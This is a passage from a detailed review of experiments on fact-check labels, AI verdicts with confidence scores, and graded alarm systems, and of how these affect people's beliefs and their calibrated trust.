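The evidence for this backfire is tentative. Blanchar and Norris had expected political knowledge to cancel the effect of the tags, not reverse it. The p-value for the knowledgeable Trump voters was .069 after a correction for multiple tests, and only about 50 people in the sample were that knowledgeable. The researchers were more confident in the weaker conclusion that the tags became less effective as Trump voters' political knowledge rose.

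The experiment also had no group that saw a "false" tag. Knowledgeable Trump voters may have resisted because "disputed" sounded like an admission that the question was open, in which case a firmer tag would have worked better. Or they may have disliked Twitter telling them what to think, in which case a firmer tag could have worked worse. They may also have treated the tag as evidence for the post, since someone who thinks Twitter is more likely to dispute Trump's true claims than his false ones has a reason to believe the posts it disputes. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

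Clayton and colleagues had also expected people to resist tags on stories that suited their politics, but generally found that they did not. One explanation they offer is that few participants had seen the headlines before. By contrast, anyone who followed the 2020 election already had a view about fraud. An AI fact-checker will check both kinds of claim, and results from unfamiliar headlines may overstate how well verdicts correct beliefs about well-known claims.

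An AI tool might provoke less hostility than Twitter did, given Horne's results for people who distrust the news media. But users' partisanship could still affect how they respond if the tool seems unsure. In the experiment by Amaddio and colleagues, participants' political views had more influence when the automated fact-checker's stated accuracy was lower. A low confidence score on a single claim could plausibly have a similar effect.

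### Truth scales in 30 studies and in one experiment

The broadest evidence that graded verdicts may correct false beliefs less effectively comes from *Fact-Checking* (Walter, Cohen and colleagues, 2020), a meta-analysis of 30 effects from research on political misinformation, with 20,963 participants in total. Fact-checks moved beliefs towards the truth by an average of 0.29 standard deviations. The effect was weaker when a fact-check used a truth scale or refuted only part of a claim, and when the claim came from an election campaign.

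*Rated false* (Ordway, 2020), a roundup of research for journalists, quotes a stronger version of the result: "the inclusion of graphical elements appears to backfire and attenuate correction of misinformation". "Backfire" is misleading here, since attenuating a correction only makes it weaker. The abstract gives the direction of the difference but not its size, so a scale could reduce a fact-check's effect by a tenth or by half.

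*Correcting political and consumer misperceptions* (Amazeen, Thorson and colleagues, 2017) tested truth scales directly. Participants read a misleading claim from either a breakfast cereal company or a politician. They were then randomly assigned to see a written fact-check from an invented organisation, the same kind of fact-check with a meter added, or no fact-check. The American Press Institute's *New research on political fact checking* gives the average scores, with lower scores meaning that people were less misled.

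| Who made the claim | No fact-check | Text only | Text and meter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cereal company | 39.21 | 32.78 | 30.88 |
| Politician | 42.08 | 39.73 | 40.25 |

The text lowered the score for the cereal claim by 6.4 points, and the meter lowered it by another 1.9. For the politician's claim, the text lowered it by 2.4 points and the meter made no real difference. Some journalists had feared that a meter would make partisans reject the correction or turn against the organisation behind it, but Amazeen and colleagues found no increase in either. When they let participants choose a format, just over half picked the one with the meter.

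The Institute for Public Relations, in a summary of the experiment, suggests why the topic mattered. People who don't much care about cereal advertising welcome a cue they can take in at a glance. The graphic adds little for those who care about politics, because they tend to read the text closely. Many members of the opposing party had also disbelieved the politician from the start, so they had no false belief to correct.

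A truth scale was associated with weaker correction in the meta-analysis but not in the experiment. One possible reason is that Walter and colleagues compared different studies with one another, and studies that use a truth scale may also differ from the others in ways such as the claims they test, the people they recruit and the length of the text. As an invented example, suppose that scales have no effect, that corrections of campaign statements have an effect of 0.15, and that all other corrections have an effect of 0.35. If 8 of 10 studies with a scale are about campaigns, but only 5 of 20 without one are, the average effect is 0.19 with a scale and 0.30 without. The scale would then appear to reduce the effect by about a third.

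This is plausible because the best-known truth scales belong to PolitiFact and the Washington Post, which check politicians. Researchers can adjust for such differences statistically, but 30 effects are a small sample for adjusting for topic, format and completeness together.

Random assignment avoids this problem. In Amazeen and colleagues' experiment, the people who saw the meter differed only by chance from those who didn't, so the meter probably caused the improvement for the cereal claim. But the experiment tested only two claims and one design of meter, while the meta-analysis covered years of research by many teams. A meter that works on cereal advertising may not work on every consumer claim.

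Amazeen and colleagues' experiment and the meta-analysis may also have measured different things. The meter in the experiment repeated a firm verdict of "false" in graphic form, and no participant saw an intermediate rating. The result suggests that an AI tool can safely put a dial beside its explanation when the dial points firmly to "false", but it doesn't show what happens when the dial reads 35%. Some of the studies in the meta-analysis may have used intermediate ratings such as "mostly false". Those ratings could justifiably weaken a correction, because readers should give up only part of their belief in a claim that is partly right.

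### People who exchanged probabilities

Graded answers did better than binary ones in an experiment where people judged news in groups. Guilbeault, Woolley and Becker (2021), in *Probabilistic social learning improves the public's judgments of news veracity*, put 900 people into groups of 20. Each group judged four news items, two true and two false according to Snopes. In 15 groups, people answered yes or no to whether an item was true. In the other 30, they rated the likelihood that it was true from 0 to 100. Everyone answered three times. Before the second and third rounds, people in the yes-or-no groups saw the percentage of their group's previous votes for each side, and people in the other groups saw their group's average likelihood. The researchers paid people according to the accuracy of their final answers.

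Participants who gave likelihoods had nearly eight times the odds of revising their answers in the right direction as those who answered yes or no. Part of that advantage comes from the scale itself, because someone who starts to doubt a false story can lower her rating from 60 to 55, but her yes-or-no answer stays the same until she stops believing the story.

A fairer comparison treats every likelihood above 50 as "true" and every one below 50 as "false". On that measure, people who started out wrong were still more likely to end up right in the groups that exchanged likelihoods, though the difference was only just significant (p = .05). It was clearer for the collective answers of whole groups (p < .01). The researchers counted an answer of exactly 50 as wrong, so someone who began at 50 and moved slightly in the right direction counted as having corrected an error. This may have slightly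 inflated the likelihood groups' results.

On five of the six topics, groups that exchanged likelihoods corrected themselves more often than groups that exchanged yes-or-no answers. The format made no difference on health, the subject of Tang and colleagues' experiment. The gaps were largest on terrorism and domestic news, where none of the yes-or-no groups that began with the wrong answer corrected themselves. But each of those two topics had only one news item, so the size of the gap may be due to the particular story.

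Party differences also narrowed. Republicans were initially more inclined than Democrats to believe the items, and in the yes-or-no groups they remained about 14 percentage points more inclined to do so. In the other groups the gap, initially 7 points, shrank by 5 points and was no longer statistically significant. Guilbeault and colleagues describe this as eliminating polarisation, which goes too far because the gap was small at the start and a gap can be real without being statistically significant.

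Likelihoods could help a group judge a story by giving more weight to its better informed members. Suppose 12 members of a group think a true story has a 45% chance of being true, and the other 8, who know something about the subject, give it 90%. A vote would produce a 60% majority for "false", but the average likelihood is 63%, which correctly favours "true". If the 8 confident people were wrong, the average would mislead the group.

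That advantage only partly carries over to AI verdicts. The participants learned from peers who brought different knowledge and could change their minds between rounds, whereas an AI verdict comes from one system. The yes-or-no groups also saw the percentage of votes for each side, so everyone received a graded signal. The groups differed in how finely people could express their own beliefs. Guilbeault and colleagues recommend that fact-checkers and social media companies present news in more probabilistic terms, but their results support this better for a system that collects users' ratings than for one that shows them a machine's verdict.

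### When a smaller shift is the right one

Except for Guilbeault and colleagues' experiment, this research judged formats by how much they reduced belief in false or misleading claims, so the label that reduced belief the most always came out best. That standard makes sense for plainly false claims, where a graded verdict that leaves readers half convinced has failed. But when the evidence is mixed, readers who end up half convinced have understood it correctly, and a label that convinces them the claim is false has misled them.

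Suppose readers initially give each of 100 claims a 60% chance of being true. Fifty of the claims actually have a 3% chance, and the other 50, where the evidence is mixed, have a 40% chance. A flat "False" lowers readers' estimate to 0% if they accept it. Suppose a hedged label lowers it 70% as far, to 18%. The 70% is loosely based on the ratio between the two tags' effects in Clayton and colleagues' experiment. The table gives the expected Brier scores of readers' beliefs, where lower is better.

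| Claims | After "False" (belief 0%) | After the hedged label (belief 18%) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 claims with a 3% chance of being true | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| 50 claims with a 40% chance of being true | 0.40 | 0.29 |

The hedged label does slight harm on near-certain falsehoods and much more good on the other set of claims. If a tool had to put the same label on everything, the hedged one would be better unless near-certain falsehoods made up more than about 84% of the claims it checked. The share may well be higher than that for a professional fact-checker who picks out the worst rumours, but it is probably lower for a chatbot that checks whatever people paste into it.

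A tool could avoid the trade-off by using "False" for the first set and hedging only on the second. A percentage does this automatically, but only if readers respond to the difference between 3% and 40%. Tang and colleagues did not detect such a response on false posts.

Measuring only how far belief falls also leaves out claims that turn out to be true. *Fact-check?* (2026), a study of what people ask fact-checkers to verify, points out that "true" verdicts are rare, even though confirming accurate content can strengthen belief in it. It also cites survey experiments in which fact-checking and media literacy lessons made people doubt true information as well as false. In *Spotting False News and Doubting True News*, a meta-analysis of how people judge news, Pfänder and Altay (2025) conclude that discernment has more room to improve through raising belief in true news than through lowering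 belief in false news. In Clayton and colleagues' study, only 29% of people accepted a typical false headline when it had no tag, so even a perfect "false" label could have changed the minds of at most that 29%.

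## Do users notice when the AI's verdict is wrong or unsure?

Clayton et al. and Tang et al. tested only correct verdicts. A real tool will sometimes label an accurate story "False" or report that it is unsure. How well users' trust is calibrated depends on whether they notice these cases.

### Labels that were wrong on purpose

In the simplest test, a chatbot experiment, Lim and Perrault gave half of the headlines a wrong true/false label. Participants saw 16 headlines in an imitation WhatsApp chat and rated each one from "definitely false" to "definitely true". The chat attributed the labels to the Singapore government, the *Straits Times* newspaper or an AI system, or gave no source. Participants' ratings agreed with 71% of the right labels and 53% of the wrong ones.

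The 53% overstates the labels' influence, because some people would have misjudged those headlines without a label. The experiment had no unlabelled headlines for comparison, so the labels' effect can only be estimated. Participants correctly judged 71% of the headlines with correct labels and 47% of those with wrong labels. If correct and wrong labels have equally large effects, people would have judged about 59% correctly on their own, and a correct label raised accuracy by roughly 12 percentage points while a wrong one lowered it by the same amount.

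People followed the AI's labels most often (68%) and the government's least often (58%). Yet they said they trusted the government most, at 5.45 out of 7, and AI least, at 4.51. Their ratings were also most accurate with the AI's labels when those labels were right, and least accurate when they were wrong. Lim and Perrault suggest that people saw the government's labels as self-defence, since many of the headlines were about government policy, and saw a computer as neutral. A designer who relied on the questionnaire would have expected the AI to be the source least likely to mislead people.

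### What a wrong AI verdict costs

Researchers at Purdue University have studied the mistakes of real models instead of errors planted by experimenters. *The Effects of AI-based Credibility Indicators* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2022) reports two experiments, with 538 and 1,098 people, in which participants saw COVID-19 news stories with binary verdicts from a simple classifier that was right 75% of the time. Many participants could also see how earlier participants had judged the same story. People shifted their answers towards the classifier's verdict whether it was right or wrong. In the first experiment, the gains from correct verdicts and the losses from wrong ones left no clear overall effect on accuracy.

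Participants who judged each story before seeing the AI's verdict were still more likely to change their answer when the verdict contradicted it, even if most earlier participants had agreed with their original answer. Lu and colleagues suspect that people take disagreement as a sign that the model has information they lack. That is reasonable if the model is good, but it also leads people to abandon correct answers.

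These experiments are now mostly of historical interest, but the same group has since tested how much the model's accuracy matters. The third experiment in *Understanding the Effects of AI-based Credibility Indicators* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2025) used health headlines that most people find hard to judge, with unaided accuracy mostly between 50% and 60%. In the main part of the experiment, 373 participants saw either no AI verdict, verdicts from a model that was right 80% of the time, or verdicts from one that was right 55% of the time. The table gives the change in people's accuracy, in standard deviations, compared with those who saw no AI verdict on the same headlines.

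| Model's accuracy | When the verdict was right | When the verdict was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | +0.23 | −0.41 |
| 55% | +0.29 | −0.46 |

A wrong verdict did more harm (0.41) than a right one did good (0.23). The 80% model still helped overall, because (0.8 × 0.23) − (0.2 × 0.41) is about 0.10, which matches the overall improvement the researchers measured. The same calculation for the 55% model gives −0.05, and the researchers found no benefit from it. If people kept reacting this way, a model would have to be right somewhere between 61% and 64% of the time before it did more good than harm. The threshold would be higher for headlines that people judge well on their own.

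People followed the weak model about as readily as the strong one. They had little chance to do otherwise, because the researchers did not reveal the answers until the end and the verdicts came without any score. Social media users are often in the same position, and may see dozens of labels without ever finding out which were wrong.

Other people's opinions did little to protect participants from the AI's mistakes. Participants could see how their peers had judged each headline, but those peers had seen the same AI verdict, so the model's mistakes reached participants both directly and through their peers' judgments. Lu and colleagues found that participants sensibly gave their peers' opinions slightly less weight when most peers agreed with the AI, but the adjustment was too small.

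The researchers also added an invented expert who was right half the time. The odds of a correct answer were about 1.4 times as high when the expert was right as when the expert was wrong. For the AI verdict, the ratio was about 5, according to the published regression. The difference may be partly because the headlines the model got wrong were also harder for people to judge. But an expert's disagreement didn't stop people from following a wrong AI verdict.

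### A verdict of "unsure" on a false story

In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2024) found a case where an unsure verdict was no safer than a wrong one. They asked ChatGPT 3.5 whether 40 political headlines were likely to be true and showed its answers to some of their 2,159 American participants. Half of the participants said whether they believed each headline, and the other half said whether they would share it.

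| | Called true | Unsure | Called false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 true headlines | 3 | 13 | 4 |
| 20 false headlines | 0 | 2 | 18 |

The model correctly labeled 90% of the false headlines, but its answers didn't improve people's discernment, measured as the gap between their belief in true and in false headlines. That gap was 4.5 percentage points smaller among people who saw the answers than among those who didn't, though the difference was not statistically significant. Belief in the four true headlines that the model labeled false fell by 12.75 points. Belief in the two false headlines it was unsure about rose by 9.12 points (95% confidence interval: 1.7 to 16.4), and willingness to share them rose by about as much.

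The first effect is ordinary overreliance, but the second needs more explanation. The AI's uncertainty may have made skeptical readers less sure that a headline was false. Someone who gives a headline a 20% chance of being true, and then reads that an AI can't rule it out, may raise her estimate to 40% or 50%. Participants could answer only yes or no, so a small shift near the middle would count as a complete change of mind.

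This would also explain why the result seems to contradict other research. Experiments by Kim and colleagues, which Warren and colleagues cite, found that openings such as "I'm not sure, but..." made people less likely to rely on a chatbot's wrong answers. In those experiments the chatbot was hedging its own answer, whereas doubt about somebody else's claim can raise or lower a reader's belief in it, depending on what the reader believed beforehand.

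Readers may also have taken "unsure" as a sign that a headline was true. The model had called 22 of the 40 headlines false, so a headline without that label could seem credible by comparison. This would have been good reasoning, because 13 of the 15 headlines marked unsure were true. But readers who reasoned this way should also have become more confident in those 13, and the researchers don't report a significant increase for them.

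The wording of the unsure answers could also have contributed. They often opened with "it is possible that" the event had happened, and the disclaimer that the model had no information about it came only afterward. A hurried reader might remember only the opening.

Only two headlines fall into this category, so it is hard to choose between these explanations. Random assignment makes it likely that ChatGPT's answers raised belief in those two stories, but it can't show that unsure verdicts generally do this. DeVerna and colleagues mention earlier research in which people took an uncertain fact-check to mean that the claim was false.

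Human fact-checks did much better in the same study, raising discernment by 18 points, mostly by increasing belief in true headlines. However, these checks were always right, opened by stating plainly that the claim was true or false, and commented on the publisher's reliability. The researchers also added this group a year after the others. The comparison therefore shows the value of clear, correct verdicts more than any advantage of human authors.

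In another group, participants could choose whether to open the AI's answer. When they opened it, they were 29 points more likely to believe false headlines that the model had called false than when they left it closed. The answers probably didn't cause this. People may have opened them mainly for stories they already believed, and kept believing them after seeing the model's answer.

The model in this experiment is long out of date. It answered from memory, so it often had no information about the events in the newer headlines, most of which were true. Current AI fact-checkers can search the web, and Yang's test of GPT-5.4 suggests they will produce far fewer wrong verdicts. They should also return unsure verdicts mainly when evidence is limited.

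People's reactions may have changed less than the models have. In the experiment, the model wrongly called 20% of the true headlines false, and each error lowered belief in the headline by 12.75 points, or about 2.6 points averaged over all true headlines. If a better tool did this to 2% of true headlines and people reacted the same way, the average loss would be about 0.3 points. However, Amaddio and colleagues found that people give more weight to a tool they consider accurate, so each error could lower belief by more.

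### Readers who could check the evidence

People in these experiments saw little besides the headline, the AI's answer and sometimes other people's opinions. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 people much more. Each participant saw eight claims from professional fact-checking sites. Each claim came with an AI's verdict, its certainty as a percentage, and two excerpts of evidence that participants could click to open. One group also read the reasons for the verdict, another read the reasons for the AI's level of certainty, and a third read only a sentence repeating the verdict and the percentage.

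Four of the eight verdicts were right and four were wrong. Each group had two verdicts with high certainty (67% to 78%) and two with low certainty (29% to 49%). Participants imagined that their job was to publish assessments of claims, and they had five minutes to decide whether to use the AI's prediction or do more research. The researchers had first planned to ask whether the claim was true, but people in a pilot study read the evidence and ignored the AI.

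The table shows how often participants used the prediction.

| | Reasons for the certainty | Reasons for the verdict | No explanation | All groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict right | 71% | 76% | 73% | 73% |
| Verdict wrong | 32% | 39% | 36% | 36% |
| High certainty | 58% | 66% | 64% | 63% |
| Low certainty | 46% | 50% | 44% | 47% |

People used correct verdicts about twice as often as wrong ones. The gap of 38 percentage points is about twice the 18 points in Lim and Perrault's experiment, though the two tasks differ. Participants in the newer experiment could put off a decision by choosing "do more research", so that choice doesn't always mean they had spotted an error. Someone who chose it for a correct verdict may just have been careful.

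The type of explanation made no significant difference to any of these results. Some participants understandably found the reasons for the AI's certainty contradictory. The explanation for one claim, that windmills never repay the energy used to build them, listed one quotation that made the AI more certain the claim was false and two that made it less certain. Those two quotations only repeated words from the claim.

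High certainty made people 16 points more likely to use the AI's prediction. The published results don't show whether this effect was the same for right and wrong verdicts, which is the crucial question for a probability indicator. Warren and colleagues report the effects of certainty and correctness separately, but they report no test of whether one depended on the other and no figures for the four combinations.

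If the certainty score affected reliance equally for right and wrong verdicts, people would have relied on about 81% of right verdicts and 44% of wrong ones when certainty was high, and 65% and 28% when it was low. The gap would be about 38 points at either level, so the score would have changed how much people relied on the AI without helping them tell its right verdicts from its wrong ones. Other patterns would fit the published averages equally well, and the researchers' data could show which one occurred.

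The certainty scores in this experiment contained no information about whether a verdict was correct, since half of the verdicts were right at both the high and low levels. Even a clear result would therefore reveal little about the effect of an informative score. The high scores averaged about 74%, which was overconfident by 24 points, and the low ones averaged 36%, which was underconfident by 14. People still relied more on the overconfident verdicts. This is one of the more direct demonstrations that a miscalibrated score can change reliance, although each combination of certainty and correctness had only two claims, so the claims themselves may account for part of the difference.

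The low scores also didn't mean what participants were told. The instructions described the percentage as confidence that the verdict was correct, but the researchers calculated it from entropy, a measure of how evenly the model spread its probability over "true", "false" and "not enough information". With three options, the most probable one must have at least a third of the probability, so 31% can't be the chance that the AI's preferred verdict was right. If "False" did have a 31% chance of being right, the claim would be more likely to be true than false, unless much of the remaining probability was on "not enough information". Participants still used almost half of the low-certainty verdicts, which suggests that few of them took the number literally.

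Users' ability to spot errors probably came mostly from the evidence. For example, the AI rated the claim that all tea bags contain harmful microplastics "True" with 73% certainty, but one of the excerpts contained the words "not all tea bags". It also rejected a claim that Lagan Valley is one of the least wooded areas in Northern Ireland, with 78% certainty, although an excerpt said the claim was fair. Anyone who opened the evidence had a good chance of noticing these errors.

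Only three participants never opened any of the evidence excerpts, and 64% opened both excerpts for every claim. Participants said they had used the evidence in 68% of their decisions and the certainty score in 31%. In the two groups that read a proper explanation, 55% and 57% of people opened every excerpt, compared with 83% of those without one, but they didn't accept significantly more wrong verdicts.

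This result would look worse in ordinary use, for two reasons. First, the excerpts were short and one click away, whereas in earlier studies with links to outside pages, only 10% to 28% of people followed them. Second, readers could spot the errors by checking the evidence. If the council's notice about Eastmere library were out of date, a reader who checked it carefully would agree with the wrong verdict and feel surer of it.

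The results on participants' trust ratings are less clear. The paper reports that people who trusted the AI more also used its predictions more, with a correlation of 0.43, but it gives negative correlations for each of the three groups. Since the groups had nearly the same average trust and reliance, these results can't both be right, and one presumably has the wrong sign. The paper also reports that people who trusted the AI less used the evidence more (a correlation of −0.29), which fits one participant's comment that they "didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed".

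### When two checks agree

Some users go further and test the verdict themselves. In *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)*, Thinh, Du and colleagues (2026) observed 22 people checking statistical claims in a news-style article. A browser extension gave them an automatic AI check, an AI chat, a table of the underlying data and a tool for making charts. Some participants started with the AI and confirmed its answer by hand, some worked in the opposite order, and some used both side by side. Participants mostly used charts to check the AI's conclusions. Their trust in the AI grew when several tools agreed and fell when its outputs were inconsistent.

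Calibrated trust should work this way, provided the checks are independent. Suppose an AI is right about 80% of true/false claims, a reader's own chart leads her to the right answer 70% of the time, and their errors are unrelated. When the two agree, the AI is right about 90% of the time (0.56 out of 0.62). When they disagree, it is right only 63% of the time (0.24 out of 0.38). Her own check is less reliable than the AI, but she can still use it to decide which verdicts to doubt.

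Two AI tools may agree because they share a mistake. If the chat runs on the same model as the automatic check and always repeats its errors, the chance of a right answer stays at 80% when they agree, even if the agreement feels reassuring. The same problem arose in the Purdue experiments, where the peers had seen the AI's verdict. The FYI study had only 22 participants, too few to show whether people distinguish between real and apparent confirmation. Its method also works only for claims that come with a dataset, so it wouldn't work for a rumour about a library.

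A tool could encourage checking by withholding its verdict. In *Keep talking and nobody decides*, Mortaga, Sieger and colleagues tried this with 99 people at the University of Lübeck. Each person judged five social media posts with one chatbot and five with another. One chatbot opened by saying that the post "may", "probably" or "definitely" did or didn't contain misinformation. The other said only that there were many opinions about the post and asked how it could help.

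People judged about 82% of the posts correctly with the first chatbot and 76% with the second (p = .010), a difference of about one post for every three people. They sent the second chatbot slightly more messages, 1.29 per post compared with 1.14, but this did not make up for the missing verdict. They trusted the two systems about equally.

The result suggests that more thinking doesn't always lead to better answers. Mortaga and colleagues don't report results separately for right and wrong recommendations, so it doesn't show that people can recognise a bad one. If the first chatbot was always right, people would have done best by following it. The study also doesn't compare binary and graded verdicts, since "may", "probably" and "definitely" already express different degrees of confidence.

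### When a score improves the final answer

In *Effect of confidence and explanation on accuracy and trust calibration in AI-assisted decision making* (2020), Zhang, Liao and Bellamy reported that showing people an AI's confidence helped them calibrate their trust but wasn't enough to make their decisions more accurate. They suggested that people also need knowledge that the AI lacks, so that they can correct its errors.

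Comparing probabilities supports this explanation. A reader should follow the AI whenever it is more likely to be right about a claim than she would be judging alone. A score can improve her accuracy only if it reveals some claims on which she is the better judge.

A hypothetical tool checks 100 claims. It has a 90% chance of being right on each of 60 claims and a 60% chance on each of the other 40. A reader who is right 70% of the time on her own would get these results.

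| What the tool shows | What the reader does | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| No score | Follows every verdict | 78 |
| 90% on the strong verdicts, 60% on the weak ones | Follows the strong verdicts and judges the other 40 claims herself | 82 |
| 90% on everything (overconfident on the weak verdicts) | Follows every verdict | 78 |
| 60% on everything (underconfident on the strong verdicts) | Judges every claim herself | 70 |

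The accurate scores gain her four right answers. In this example, overconfident scores only make her miss that gain, while underconfident scores make her ignore a tool that is more accurate than she is. With a worse tool, overconfidence is the greater danger. If the tool were right on only 55 of the 100 claims but showed 90% on all of them, she would follow it and lose 15 right answers.

She also gains only if she judges the weak claims better than the tool does, and claims with little evidence are hard for people too. If she were right on only 55% of the 40 weak claims, judging them herself would leave her with 76 right answers, two fewer than if she had followed every verdict. Her answers would get worse even though her trust followed the tool's reliability quite closely. For those claims, she would need a better source than her first impression, such as a phone call to the library.

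The score also has to separate right verdicts from wrong ones. Wording matched to a model's internal confidence can do this, as described earlier, but the certainty scores in Warren and colleagues' experiment could not.

Finally, people have to respond strongly enough to the score. Suppose again that the reader is right 70% of the time on all the claims. She follows 75% of the strong verdicts and 59% of the weak ones, a 16-point gap like the one between high and low certainty in that experiment, and judges the rest herself. She gets about 77 of 100 claims right. If she had followed the same number of verdicts but ignored the score, she would have got between 75 and 76 right. Even with perfectly calibrated scores, a response this weak gains her only about one right answer in 100.

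## How many grades can people use?

People can respond far more strongly to a grade than Warren and colleagues' participants did. In *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*, Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk describe an experiment on industrial alarms in which people acted on 99% of the more reliable alerts and 31% of the less reliable ones. The gap was 68 percentage points, compared with 16 between high and low certainty in the fact-checking experiment. The alarm system had only two grades of alert, and people had practised with it beforehand.

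Human factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, have compared two-level and graded alarms since the 1980s. Their participants typically make a hundred or more decisions in a row. In many experiments, they hear a buzzer after each mistake during practice and later lose money for errors. Few misinformation experiments include anything similar, so alarm research gives a better idea of how many grades people can use once they know what each one means.

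### Why operators ignore alarms

Designers of binary alarms usually set the threshold low because they consider a missed danger worse than a needless interruption. This causes many false alarms. After enough of them, operators respond slowly or stop responding, which researchers call the "cry wolf" effect. Operators who can check alarms against other information may instead check nearly all of them and neglect their other work.

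Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, measured how reliable an alarm must be before people obey it. In the first of their four experiments, 56 students ran a simulated chemical plant. They calculated orders for chemicals while an alarm system inspected containers of the finished product, and decided whether to rework each container. Depending on the group, the alarms were right 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the time. By the second half, people acted on about 16% of the alarms in the 10% group and nearly all of them in the 70% and 90% groups.

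People did best to ignore an alarm that was usually wrong, because a needless repair lost them as many points as a missed fault. Of the 35 people whose alarms were right half the time or less, 16 ignored more than 90% of them. Another 16 obeyed some and ignored others, often in rough proportion to the alarm's reliability, a habit known as probability matching. When most alarms are false, this causes more mistakes than ignoring them all, just as following a random 75% of a fact-checker's verdicts causes avoidable mistakes.

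The cry wolf effect was much smaller when people could check whether an alarm was genuine. It stayed small even when checking took more effort, though the workload from other tasks did affect it.

### Dividing the alerts by reliability

A likelihood alarm adds a second threshold above the first, so weak signals trigger a "warning" and strong ones an "alarm". The green light for normal operation stays the same. Wiczorek and colleagues used such a system in the same simulated plant, where 30 of every 100 containers were faulty. All versions of their system flagged 68 containers, 29 of them faulty, and differed only in their labels. The counts of faulty containers below are calculated from the published percentages.

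| System, counting the green light as a level | Alerts | Containers that were really faulty |
|---|---|---|
| Two levels | 68 alarms | 29 (43%) |
| Three levels | 16 alarms | 14 (88%) |
| | 52 warnings | 15 (29%) |
| Four levels | 16 alarms | 14 (88%) |
| | 18 higher warnings | 9 (50%) |
| | 34 lower warnings | 6 (18%) |

With the binary alarm, someone who repairs all 68 containers makes 39 needless repairs, and someone who ignores all 68 misses 29 faults. With three levels, someone who repairs the 16 containers that trigger an alarm and ignores those that trigger a warning makes 2 needless repairs and misses 15 faults, for a total of 17 mistakes. The three levels help, even though the detector is no better, because they let people act on its strong signals without also acting on its weak ones.

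The fourth level can't reduce mistakes further. The higher warnings are right half the time, so she makes nine mistakes on them whether she repairs all 18 containers or none. Any advantage over three levels has to come from people making better use of the labels.

"Warning" is also a misleading name for the middle level of the three-level system. A container with a warning has a 29% chance of being faulty, compared with 30% for a container picked at random, so the operator has no reason to worry more than she did before the warning.

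### What a second grade of alert changed

The 99% and 31% come from an earlier experiment by Wiczorek and Manzey, with 60 participants and the same split of 16 alarms and 52 warnings. Each person used either the binary or the three-level system. Half of each group could check a container by opening a picture that showed for certain whether it was faulty. Everyone practised on 60 containers, with a buzzer sounding after each mistake, and then handled 100 more while also ordering chemicals.

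| | Binary alarms | Three-level system: alarms | Three-level system: warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| No checking possible: acted on the alert | 67% | 99% | 31% |
| Checking possible: acted without checking | 1% | 63% | 1% |
| Checking possible: checked first | 92% | 37% | 92% |

The three-level system shifted the cry wolf effect to the warnings, where ignoring an alert was usually right. People who couldn't check made fewer wrong decisions with three levels than with two, while those who could check made few mistakes with either system.

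People also filled more orders with the three-level system, whether or not they could check the alerts. When they could, they checked about 54 of the 68 alerts, compared with about 63 with the binary alarm, so they had more time for other work. The researchers conclude that checking slowed the ordering task only for users of the binary alarm, but their test of whether the slowdown differed between the two systems was far from significant.

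Trust was higher for the three-level system (p = .003), even though both systems used the same detector. One explanation is that a false "too high" reduces people's trust more than a false "possibly too high". With the three-level system, people also followed the alerts that warranted it and mostly ignored the rest, which is evidence that their trust was better calibrated.

When people could check the alerts, trust in the three-level system fell slightly over time and trust in the binary one rose. Wiczorek and Manzey suggest this happened because users of the three-level system mainly checked warnings, and so kept seeing its least reliable alerts. Readers who open the sources only under "low confidence" verdicts could underestimate a fact-checker's reliability for the same reason.

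### Four levels that people used as two

Wiczorek and colleagues then compared two, three and four levels with 44 students who could not check the alerts. The table shows how many alerts people acted on. The last two columns are estimates that assume people could not tell genuine alerts from false ones within a level.

| System | Alerts people acted on | Wrong decisions on alerts | Fewest possible |
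|---|---|---|---|
| Two levels | 38 of 68 alarms | 35 | 29 |
| Three levels | 16 of 16 alarms, 12 of 52 warnings | 22 | 17 |
| Four levels | 16 of 16 alarms, 12 of 18 higher warnings, 1 of 34 lower warnings | 18 | 17 |

People made significantly fewer wrong decisions with three levels than with two, and fewer still with four. They improved mainly by making fewer needless repairs, and the number of missed faults did not differ significantly. With four levels, people came very close to the best possible result.

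Users treated the lower warnings almost like a green light and acted on most of the higher ones, so they may have reduced the four levels to two. If so, a binary alarm with its threshold in the middle should work just as well.

In *Do we really need more stages?*, Zirk, Wiczorek and Manzey (2019) tested this by comparing the three systems above with a stricter binary alarm that was right 69% of the time. They analysed data from 59 people and again found that users merged neighbouring levels. Ten of the 14 people with the four-level system ignored at least 90% of the lower warnings, and half of the group acted on at least 90% of the higher ones.

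People using the stricter binary alarm told faulty containers from good ones significantly better than people using any other system. The four-level system was significantly better than the ordinary binary alarm, but the three-level system was not. The stricter alarm does not flag about seven of the 30 faults by design, but its users still missed the fewest faults because they had stopped ignoring alarms.

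This result depends partly on the scoring, which penalized a missed fault no more than a needless repair. If the penalty for a missed fault were more than about five times that for a needless repair, a worker would score better by always obeying the low-threshold alarm than by always obeying the strict one. Graded alerts also leave the choice of threshold to the worker, as percentages do for readers whose mistakes have different consequences.

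Adding levels beyond four has brought no clear benefit. Balaud and Manzey (2015), in *The more the better?*, compared three, four and five levels with 48 participants. People made a higher percentage of correct decisions with four or five levels than with three, but four and five did not differ significantly. Zirk and colleagues mention a 1991 study that compared four, six and eight levels and found no significant differences between them. The Berlin experiments had only about 15 people per group, so they could easily have missed a small advantage. None of these experiments tested percentages, which have a hundred possible levels, though people may well sort percentages into a few groups.

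### When extra levels did not help

In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, Wickens and Colcombe found that adding a third level to a binary alert did not make pilots generally faster or more accurate at spotting traffic conflicts. In each of two experiments, 12 student pilots kept a cursor on target while watching a small traffic display for conflicts, meaning aircraft that would pass within three miles. An automated alert was either binary or had an extra "maybe" level for aircraft close to that limit. In the first experiment, the pilots' errors on the cursor task were about 7% larger with the extra level.

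The published event counts suggest why. In the Berlin experiments, the second threshold raised the reliability of an alarm from 43% to 88%. In the first cockpit experiment, the top alert was right 81% of the time and the binary alert 78%; in the second, the figures were 71% and 72%. Pilots therefore had little reason to treat the top alert differently from a binary one. The "maybe" alerts were right about half the time, so pilots still had to look at the traffic display.

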